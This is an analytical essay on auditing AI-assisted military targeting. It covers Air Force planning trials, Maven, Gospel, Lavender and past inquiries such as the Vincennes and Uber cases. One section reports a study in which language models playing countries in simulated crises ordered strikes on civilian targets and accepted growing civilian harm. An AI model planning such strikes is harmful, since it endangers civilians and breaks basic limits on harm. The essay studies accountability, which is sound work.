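Before showing an officer the file, an interviewer should therefore ask what the officer remembers, and keep that answer separate from anything the officer says after reading the file. The inquiry can then compare both with the access log. If the log shows that the officer never opened the image at full size, a detailed memory of studying the trucks is doubtful. Witnesses can be wrong about facts as well as reasons. Some of the USS *Vincennes* crew remembered an airliner descending when the ship's data showed it climbing.

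These experiments are an imperfect guide to how trained officers behave. Most people have no settled criteria for choosing between two strangers' faces, and the choice has no consequences. A targeting officer works from written rules, may have to defend the decision in court, and would probably notice if someone replaced a warehouse with a hospital. The experiments also relied on deliberate tricks, so they show that people can invent reasons without realising it, but not that they usually do. Professional training might reduce the effect, or it might worsen it by teaching officers language they could use to justify any approval.

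Better interviewing may also help. In 2013 Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment with a small group and guided some participants through a careful description of how they had made their choice. These participants detected about 80 per cent of the swaps, compared with about a third for the others. However, the interviews took place straight after the choice, and the method may work much less well months later, when memories have faded.

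Unreliable memories matter less when a court applies the reasonable-commander test than when it must decide whether the officer knew of a risk and ignored it. A short reason written by the officer, rather than the software, at the moment of approval would be better evidence than testimony.

### Air Force planning trials

Planning tools affect the work of a whole staff. The US Air Force has tested them in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which software developers work alongside military crews in Las Vegas for about two weeks. The second experiment, in July 2025, covered only the step of choosing the best available weapon for an already identified target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the machines made recommendations in less than ten seconds and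 produced 30 times as many options as crews working without them. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, told DefenseScoop that the software's error rates were "commensurate with human error". About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, and a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, a list of 6,000 options would contain about 1,800 invalid ones.

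The third experiment, in September 2025, tested tools that generate complete courses of action. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an official account, reports that people typically took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and that only 48 per cent of these were viable and tactically valid. The AI systems took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best system's plans were viable. Breaking Defense (2026) adds that at least one algorithm produced more plans than the people did, with fewer errors.

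These results are impressive, but they compare the best of several machines with typical human performance. Henley gives no average for all the systems and does not explain how evaluators judged viability. Ohlund put the time saving at up to 90 per cent, but going from 19 minutes to less than one saves about 95 per cent, so the two figures must come from different comparisons. The simulation could not fully represent weather, and people added its effects by hand. The organisers monitored the tools for hallucinations (false or irrelevant output) and observed none.

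Crews began the third experiment sceptical and came to trust the tools more. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a good starting point. Growing trust is good only if it matches the tools' actual reliability, and Henley reports no test of whether crews got better at spotting bad plans.

A larger experiment in May 2026 combined identifying targets, matching them with weapons or other capabilities, and generating courses of action. Sun Media (2026), a Taiwanese news outlet, reports Captain Adam Sochia's estimate that the team completed five or six tasks in an hour instead of one. That leaves 10 to 12 minutes for each task, including any checking. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that Ohlund said the analysis was still under way but early trends showed a large increase in speed.

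In *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, Edwards (2026) reports on the next experiment, whose results the Air Force announced in September 2026. The research lead said afterward that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's mental resources. Commanders could let staff use that spare capacity to check the machine's work or give them more tasks. Sochia's figures suggest that staff used at least some of it for more tasks.

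### Language models that choose targets

The Air Force trials measured whether plans were workable. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested whether language models would plan attacks on civilians. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 played opposing countries in 90 simulated crises, each lasting many turns. All three models chose some civilian targets. Llama ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini ordered 0.90. A score for the civilian harm the models accepted rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

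Newer models have replaced all three, and no human staff reviewed their choices, so the numbers are weak evidence about a current military system. Two findings still matter for reconstruction. The choice of model made a large difference to the plans. The models also accepted more harm as a crisis went on, so the last request and answer may not explain a plan, and an investigator would need the whole exchange.

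### The Brazilian Air Force pilot

Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built a language-model assistant for Brazilian image analysts that runs offline on a laptop. It searches technical manuals, passes up to five relevant extracts to the model and gives the source of its answers. They compared it with four analysts on ten multiple-choice questions about radio waves and antennas. The analysts could consult the manual but did not use the assistant.

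Three analysts answered all ten questions correctly and one got eight. They took 15 to 42 minutes, averaging 26.5. The assistant also got eight right, in 7.1 minutes. This equalled the lowest of the four analysts' scores, though Dantas and colleagues describe it as matching the human score.

The 7.1 minutes also came from a mode in which the model gave only the letter of each answer. When it had to add a justification of two to four lines, which Dantas and colleagues consider essential for auditing, it still got eight right but took 20.3 minutes, longer than the fastest analyst. A smaller model got seven right without justifications and five with them, though with ten questions this difference could easily be chance. A hurried unit would be tempted to use the fast mode, which would leave an investigator with the model's answers but no justifications.

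User feedback could also complicate a re-run. When a user gives an answer a thumbs-down and adds a comment, the software turns the comment into a standing instruction and includes it in later requests. In testing, one reviewer asked for numbered lists, and the model began to use them. A more harmful comment could change how the assistant describes every later target.

The analysts also wrote a reconnaissance report on a target by hand and rated the mental demand at 6 out of 7. Dantas and colleagues plan to have them repeat the task with the assistant. The pilot does not yet show whether the assistant makes the task easier or what happens to the analysts' notes when they use it.

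### The staff work behind the plans

With a fast planning tool, a staff might still produce the documents that support a plan, or might no longer need them. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes what a staff normally produces before it chooses a plan. When the staff studies the battlefield, it maps the area and the enemy's situation and identifies the enemy's most likely courses of action.

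Some AI models go straight from raw data to a recommendation without human-designed intermediate products. If the recommendation rests on a wrong guess about the enemy, an investigator may have no map on which to find the error. Park and colleagues propose a system that keeps the planning stages separate, and note that public evaluations of fully automated planners are still scarce.

The published results of the trials don't settle which documents survive:

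| Trial | Time | Options and errors | Intermediate staff work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second DASH experiment | Under 10 seconds for a recommendation | 30 times as many options as crews alone; errors about level with people's | Not reported |
| Third DASH experiment | Under 1 minute, against about 19 for people | 97 per cent of the best system's plans viable, against 48 per cent of people's | Not reported |
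| Brazilian pilot | 7.1 minutes, or 20.3 with justifications, against an average of 26.5 for analysts | 8 out of 10, against 10, 10, 10 and 8 | Analysts wrote the target report by hand; no test yet with AI help |

The second DASH experiment measured speed, quantity and quality, and a research team collected data on workload and teamwork. The official accounts do not report whether crews in either experiment still wrote estimates, compared options in a decision matrix or recorded objections. These results do not show whether the tools eliminated such work or the crews would have skipped it anyway in a 19-minute exercise.

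Nguyen's remark about starting points suggests also measuring how much crews change a machine's draft plan. If a crew improves the draft, its changes are direct evidence of human judgment. Saving both the draft and the approved plan would take almost no effort. If the two are identical in 98 cases out of 100, an investigator will want to know what the crew did before approving the drafts.

### Thousands of options on file

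Supporters of AI planning can reply that hurried human staffs keep poor records anyway. A staff with 20 minutes may develop two or three plans and write down the reasons for only one. Software can save every option it generates and the assumptions behind it. Ohlund describes machines exploring many courses of action while commanders carry out only some of them, which keeps alternatives open as the situation changes.

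The trials support part of this. In the second DASH experiment, 6,000 solutions to 20 problems averaged about 300 per problem, far more than any staff could write out. The tools in the third experiment accounted for risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces, all of which software could record. The Brazilian assistant stores the document title and page number with every extract in its index. None of the three trials tested whether an outsider could use such records to reconstruct a decision.

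A complete list of options could help a legal inquiry because attackers must take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm. Suppose option 212 would have achieved the same result at night, when the warehouse was empty. An investigator could find it by sorting the list by expected casualties. A human staff might never have written that option down.

But the officer probably never saw option 212. At ten seconds each, reading 6,000 options would take nearly 17 hours. The tools in the second experiment ranked their recommendations by the commander's intent, and a busy crew would presumably look at only the top few. The records therefore need to include the ranking rule and the options that appeared on the screen. Otherwise, someone who finds a file of 6,000 alternatives could conclude that the staff had considered the decision very carefully, even if the officer had looked at only three options.

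## What is known about systems in use: Maven, Gospel and Lavender

The Air Force has published some results of its planning trials, but armed forces reveal much less about the systems they use in war. Most public knowledge of those systems comes from official statements, vendors' claims, leaked documents and journalists' interviews with people who built or used them, and the rest is inference.

| System | Takes in | Shows its user | Known to record |
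|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System (US) | Satellite, drone and radar data, intercepted signals, intelligence reports (official statements, testimony) | A map with a clickable dot for each object (testimony) | A label on AI-made products at one agency (official statement); users' actions and data sources, if Maven has the vendor's usual functions (inference) |
| Gospel (Israel) | Updated intelligence (official statement) | A recommended target, usually a building (official statement, testimony) | How often analysts agree with it, if the military measures its own stated aim (inference) |
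| Lavender (Israel) | Data on people's phones, contacts and movements (testimony) | A score for each person (testimony; the military calls Lavender a database) | The scores, at least for long enough to rank people (inference) |

### Maven's inputs, screen and spread

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, because human analysts could not keep up with the footage. Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that grew out of it, combines the detections with other intelligence. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, interviewed many of the people behind both for a book published in 2026. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), an interview about the book, puts the number of data feeds at about 179.

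In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson compares the screen to a Google Earth for war. Each white dot on the map comes with details such as its elevation and coordinates, what is there, and whether it is friendly or hostile. An instrument can measure elevation, but a person or a model has to judge whether something is hostile. To an investigator with only a screenshot, both details would look equally factual. The platform can also work out which suitably armed aircraft is closest to a target, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book.

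Maven spread quickly during the war on Iran. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official, James Mazol, as saying that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, had been less willing to confirm Maven's role. In April, Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the command had acknowledged using AI tools in Iran but had not named Maven.

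"Helped" could mean that Maven proposed a target, or only that it displayed one that analysts had chosen years before. An opinion article, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), goes further, stating that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 strikes in Iran. The claim may be right, but the news report it links to cannot support the number. That report appeared on 20 March, and a week later Manson still gave the latest official count as 7,800.

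The Pentagon's AI chief estimates that Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" military data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). In March the deputy defense secretary ordered officials to make it a program of record by the end of the fiscal year, which would give it a long-term place in the budget. A single platform could make an investigator's work easier by leaving fewer places to look, but an inquiry into an older strike may need files from a tool that nobody runs any more.

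### What Maven may record

The best public evidence about Maven's records is indirect. In 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, acknowledged that the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, reports his statement. This disclosure label is a basic form of provenance, but it would help an investigator much more if it also identified the model version and the source images. It could also get lost when someone copies coordinates from the labelled product into a target folder.

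Palantir's public documentation for Foundry, its commercial data platform, describes audit logs of users' actions and a tool for tracing data back to its sources. Maven may well have similar functions, but this is an inference from a vendor's description of a different product. It doesn't show which functions US forces have switched on, how long they keep the logs, or whether the logs include the models' scores as well as users' clicks. Armed forces normally classify such material, so the absence of public logs doesn't prove that no logs exist.

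Even an excellent log inside Maven would not preserve everything an inquiry needs. When Maven's developers sought data to train an algorithm for finding submarines, they discovered that the hard drives on the Navy's submarine-hunting aircraft were wiped after each mission. *Point, click, destroy* recounts that they obtained the data after some resistance. An investigator who needed the original sensor data from such a flight would have had the same problem.

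An investigator would also need the video as the operator saw it, with Maven's marks on top, and not only the original, because the marks could affect what the operator saw. In early versions, the software assessed each frame separately, so a mark could appear and vanish several times as a person walked across the screen. Developers had to choose between an outline around an object and a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on someone's shoulder.

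The wording of records can also obscure a system's role. When US officers used Maven to find Russian forces for Ukraine, they called what they passed on "points of interest". Manson describes the term as covering anything just short of the legal definition of a target. Someone later searching the records for "target" could miss all of these points of interest.

An inquiry would also need accuracy figures for the place and time of the decision. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models with success rates of 70 per cent in Afghanistan had rates of 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven still produced ten false detections per square kilometre. Other software then uses some of these detections as input. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, describes targeting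 systems as chains of algorithms in which each one can pass its flaws to the next. If three models in a chain are each right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will be right only about 73 per cent of the time. An investigator could not tell from the final output alone which model had failed.

Whitworth claimed that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets on the battlefield". He also said that a team of 20 had outperformed the 2,000-strong targeting cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Records of the dismissed targets would be as useful to an inquiry as the rejected plans in a decision matrix.

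### Gospel and Lavender

Gospel recommends buildings and other structures for attack, while Lavender identifies people. Much of the public evidence about them comes from anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the news outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* in 2023 and 2024. According to Airwars, Israeli officers compared Gospel's output to a "mass assassination factory".

The Israeli military acknowledged Gospel in a November 2023 statement on its website, describing it as a system that uses automatic tools to produce targets quickly and gives a recommendation to an analyst. The stated goal was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the person's own identification. Near-total agreement would make the records hard to interpret, because it could mean either that Gospel was very accurate or that analysts had stopped checking. To tell which, an investigator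 would need the answers analysts gave before seeing the recommendations, as in the aircraft experiments, or results from a test that secretly included a few wrong recommendations.

Six officers told *+972* and *Local Call* in April 2024 that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Signs that raised the score included frequent changes of phone or address, which are also common among people fleeing a war. The number of people on the list depended on the cut-off that the army chose, and at one stage Lavender had marked as many as 37,000. A man with a score of 72 would be on the list with a cut-off of 70 but not 75, so anyone reconstructing his death would need both his score and the cut-off on that day.

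One officer recalled spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Officers said the main check was whether the target was a man. They said the army approved the use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after a sample check found Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. From then on, the army did not require officers to examine why Lavender had listed someone or to look at the raw intelligence.

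Reviewing all 37,000 people for 20 seconds each would have taken about 206 hours, or a week for five people. If the 90 per cent figure had held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. Both figures are illustrations, because the army did not attack everyone on the list and reviews must have varied in length. The more serious problem for reconstruction is that officers did not have to find a reason, so they would have had none to write down. Even a complete record of a review might contain little except a name, a time and a click.

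The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and denied that it was a list of operatives whom forces could attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the directives. It said the directives also require an assessment of expected military advantage and collateral damage for each target.

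The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a directive can require an independent examination that a hurried unit does not carry out. An access log showing how often and for how long analysts opened the raw intelligence could do much to settle the matter. The claim that no AI system identifies operatives is harder to accept. In a 2023 talk, a senior officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described using machine learning in the 2021 Gaza war to find unknown Hamas operatives from their resemblance to known ones. The officer added that people made the decisions. It matters less whether Lavender is called a "database" or an "AI system" than whether it calculated a score and what people did with that score.

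In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported, from internal company documents, that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI models from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen steeply during the war. Khlaaf, quoted by the AI Now Institute, called this the first confirmation "that commercial AI models are directly being used in warfare". An Israeli intelligence officer told the AP about profiles in which the only incriminating evidence was a spreadsheet titled "finals", which turned out to be a list of school students taking exams. The officer caught the mistake by opening the source, a step that Lavender's reviewers reportedly did not have to take.

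In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after *The Guardian* and its partners reported that Unit 8200 was storing huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on the company's servers. Microsoft said it had examined its own business records, not the customer's content. An investigator may likewise be able to use a supplier's invoices to show that a force was using a service in a given month, but the invoices are very unlikely to link that service to a specific strike.

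### Civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven

Even if nobody outside the military can examine individual decisions, researchers can still ask whether civilian harm changed when a system arrived. Shabibi (2026) tried this for Somalia in the study *Maven's dawn*, which Airwars and the US news site The Intercept published together in November 2026. According to Manson's book, Maven reached US special forces at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi took the strikes that Airwars had attributed to the United States and compared those from the two years before that date with those from the two years after.

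Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the results:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. Before Maven, 64 strikes killed 25 civilians, or about 0.39 per strike. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The rise in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

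The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 14 per cent to a little over 20 per cent. With so few strikes, the margin of error on this difference is about 11 percentage points, so chance alone could explain it. The number of strikes rose by far too much for chance to explain, but that rise has another obvious explanation.

In March 2017, President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. The Intercept (2020) reported that this removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants, though the White House would neither confirm nor deny the change. Strikes surged within weeks, about eight months before Maven arrived. Amnesty International counted 34 between the declaration and the end of 2017, more than in the previous five years combined. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command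 approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

Analysts and operators also may not have used Maven much at first. Manson told Hendrix that analysts found the flickering detections distracting and quickly stopped using them. According to Lawfare's account of the book, special operators disconnected the software, which "may as well have been in a closet". They returned to it after a Maven contractor helped them adjust it, and during one live raid an algorithm detected a person in the bushes whom no human had noticed. But more than half of its detections were still wrong. The "after" period therefore includes some time, perhaps months, when Maven was present but switched off.

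Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that secrecy about which strikes used AI makes it nearly impossible to draw firm conclusions. The secrecy also undermines the opposite claim, made by a Palantir spokesperson to Airwars and The Intercept, that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. If the Pentagon disclosed which of the 153 strikes had used Maven, researchers could compare them with strikes carried out without it in the same months and under the same rules. They would still have to allow for the possibility that commanders might have used Maven on harder targets.

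### The van at Barisha

On 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. During the raid, US aircraft attacked a van a few hundred metres away. The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat lost his right hand. Barakat said that the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press.

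The Pentagon rejected the claim of civilian harm in 2020, saying the men had shown hostile intent by ignoring warning shots. NPR, the US public broadcaster, sued for the documents and obtained a redacted copy of the review. According to the review, the van was first sighted at 11:26 p.m., and the warning shots landed about 15 metres in front of it at 11:27. NPR calculated that at 15 miles an hour the driver would have had two or three seconds to react. The reviewers never contacted Barakat. An analyst had recommended adding a top-secret annex with any intelligence showing that the men were combatants, but in 2023 CENTCOM found no record that anyone had written one.

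The reviewers were stricter about outside evidence. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, by a member of Airwars' staff, notes that they discounted photographs of the burnt-out van partly because the files lacked metadata, such as the time and place of each picture. Social media sites usually remove metadata. Airwars had gone through 1,300 earlier US reviews and found no requests for it.

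After NPR's reporting, the military opened a second review. NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians in its 2019 Baghdadi raid* (2024) quotes CENTCOM as saying in August 2024 that it was "nearing the end" of the review. Shabibi reports that the military never released the results.

Maven's part became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. As Shabibi retells it, most US surveillance was focused on the compound when Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack. Shabibi presents this vehicle as Barakat's van. NPR's account of the 2020 review does not mention AI, and describes troops seeing the van approach an intersection. Both accounts could be true if Maven drew the troops' attention to the van. The redacted parts of the review might mention Maven.

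If Shabibi's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle but may still have helped cause the attack. As far as anyone outside the military knows, people, not Maven, judged the men in the vehicle to be hostile, and they did so in the dark within about a minute. An investigator who knew about Maven in 2020 could have asked how long before the warning shots the detection appeared, whether the screen labeled the van as a vehicle or as a threat, and whether the commander knew how often such detections were wrong. The answers would have shown how much the troops knew about the van before they fired, which was the central issue in the review.

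### Strikes that may or may not have used AI

The link to AI at Barisha emerged after seven years, but in another case officials announced the use of AI within weeks. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. CENTCOM's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to find targets. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed him and sent his family a letter of condolence, but officials could not, or would not, connect the use of AI to his death.

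When Airwars and *The Independent* asked whether AI had contributed to the error, a spokesperson replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson added that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 Moore had described. Airwars takes this to mean that the military cannot tell whether specific strikes used AI, but the spokesperson was talking only about whether one strike was on one list. CENTCOM presumably has that list, with coordinates, so the reply may reflect what the spokesperson could look up more than what the military had recorded.

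The first reply is also weaker than it sounds. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found that none explored the technology used to choose the target. If investigators don't ask about AI, they will probably find no indication of it, whether or not anyone used it. The same gap could affect the inquiry into the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, where Maven's role remains disputed. If the assessment form recorded the systems involved, with the model version and the time of each output, reviewers could request the right logs before someone deletes them.

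## Earlier investigations that could use machine records

Investigators of four earlier disasters had machine data from the minutes or hours before people died, and could compare it with what witnesses said. Of the systems involved, only the software in Uber's test car appears to have relied on machine learning. Outsiders lack such data for Maven, Gospel and Lavender.

| Case | People killed | Machine records | Human accounts |
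|---|---|---|---|
| USS *Vincennes* shoots down Iran Air 655, 1988 | 290 | Radar tracks, transponder codes, button presses at some consoles | Testimony from the *Vincennes* and nearby ships |
| Patriot battery shoots down a British Tornado, 2003 | 2 | The Tornado's data recorder | Statements from British and US personnel |
| US drone strike in Kabul, 2021 | 10 | Drone video, the strike team's communications | 29 interviews |
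| Uber test car hits a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, 2018 | 1 | Sensor data, the software's classifications, video of the operator | An interview with the operator |

### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. Seven minutes later, two of the ship's missiles hit it. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), a courier took the ship's data tapes to a naval laboratory, which signed for them, copied them and extracted the airliner's position, height and speed second by second. The tapes also held the codes from its transponder, a device that answers radio queries to help identify an aircraft.

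The tapes show the airliner climbing steadily to 13,500 feet, where the first missile hit it. Several of the ship's crew remembered it descending. One operator recalled it at 7,800 feet shortly before the impact and said of the figure, "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind." Fogarty traced another crew member's memory of the same figure to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when it was falling into the sea.

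The mistake also appeared in a written report that the ship sent about nine and a half hours later, which gave the altitude as 7,800 feet and descending. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the public the plane had been diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts. Without the tapes, an investigator would have found the documents and several witnesses in agreement, and might well have believed them.

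The crew also thought the aircraft had sent a military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used, but the tapes contain only its civilian code. The operators probably did see a military signal, which may have come from an aircraft on the ground. One of them had left a query device set to the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. The device could show signals that the main computer never linked to a track, so the lack of a military code on the tapes is weak evidence that the operators saw none. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry, accepted that the signal had arrived but wrote that nobody could verify its source.

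The tapes had a more serious gap. Investigators could reconstruct what many operators did at their consoles, but not what the captain and two other senior officers did at theirs. They know only from testimony that an officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and that the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement. On the USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, crew members correctly remembered the aircraft climbing. One said that he and a colleague had told a senior officer it was a civilian flight, but that officer did not recall hearing this, and investigators could not resolve the disagreement from the *Vincennes* tapes.

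The records also could not establish why an operator had called out falling altitudes when his own display must have shown rising ones. Fogarty suggested that stress had led the operator to distort the data to fit an expected attack, or that he had mixed up range and altitude. Working from the same data, the reviewers disagreed about how much the false reports had mattered. Crist thought the last one may have been pivotal, while Crowe thought it unlikely to have settled the captain's decision.

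### A misclassification with written rules

On 22 March 2003 a US Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that engineers had programmed the computer with criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and that the jet met them as it began its descent. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

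The evidence conflicted on whether the Tornado's transponder, which should have prevented the attack, was working. Ground crew had checked it before the flight and found it working, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had not logged a fault. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the transponder had answered any query during the mission. The missing log entry could mean that the transponder had passed the unit's check or that the unit had not checked it, and a log that records only faults cannot show which. Similarly, if a targeting system logged an officer's objections but not the files the officer had opened, a missing objection could mean that the officer had read the file and found nothing to object to, or had never opened it.

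Both airmen were dead, so nobody could ask them about the transponder. The board concluded that it had a fault they didn't know about, "most likely" a power failure that set off no cockpit warning.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and, according to FlightGlobal (2004), was monitoring up to 50 tracks. To explain why the crew believed the computer, researchers had to look much further back than the engagement. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes how an Army research team read inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but operator training did not include this warning and taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. US Patriot units engaged targets 11 times in that war, and two of those engagements destroyed friendly aircraft.

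The scope of an inquiry also affects its findings. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found no negligence by the crew. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including Patriot's criteria and the crew's training and lack of a direct link to headquarters.

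### Eight hours of video in Kabul

On 26 August 2021, a bombing at Kabul airport killed 13 US service members. Three days later, a US drone crew was looking for a white Toyota Corolla that intelligence had linked to another planned attack. The crew followed one for eight hours and then destroyed it. The strike killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. It also killed two other men and seven children.

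The military at first defended the strike. Reporters at The New York Times then used security-camera footage from Ahmadi's workplace to show that he had been loading water containers, and a week later the Pentagon admitted its mistake. *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (Roll Call, 2021) reports that Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the data, intelligence and communications available to the strike team. His team spoke to 29 people, 22 of whom had been directly involved, according to *DoD Says Botched Afghanistan Airstrike in Final Days of War* (2021).

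Reviewing the video could correct a simple factual error. JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) reports that the strike team had failed to notice a child just before the attack. The larger mistake was that the team interpreted each new act by Ahmadi as confirming that they had the right car. The Intercept (2021) notes that the suspicious acts included picking up a laptop bag. In Army Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021), Said explains that the activity the team saw could have been nefarious but "could also be very benign".

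Said recommended putting someone in the room to challenge such interpretations. Logging that person's objections would also give a later inquiry evidence of what the team had considered.

Outsiders still cannot check most of this reconstruction because Said did not disclose the specific intelligence that led the team to Ahmadi, and the full report is classified. The New York Times later had to sue to obtain 66 redacted pages of a separate Central Command investigation, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023).

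### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, obtained the software's data from Uber. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software made of her:

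| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
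| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. If it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a moment, it predicted that she would travel along her lane as traffic does. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the software to delay braking for one second in such cases because the company was worried about false alarms, and the software gave the operator no warning during that second. A log that kept only the last label, "bicycle", would have omitted nearly all of this.

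The log gives less information about why the labels were wrong. The NTSB says the software failed to classify Herzberg as a pedestrian because its design did not consider people crossing away from a crosswalk. This explains the bad predictions better than the bad labels, since the same report describes how the software handled people it had classified as pedestrians away from crosswalks. It also doesn't explain why the software classified her as a vehicle at 4.2 seconds and a bicycle at 2.6.

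The operator told investigators that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log showed no input from her in the last 19 minutes. A camera showed her looking down for five of the last six seconds, and a streaming company's records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. The NTSB had to combine these records to conclude that the phone had distracted her, because the camera footage did not show the phone and the streaming records did not show where she was looking.

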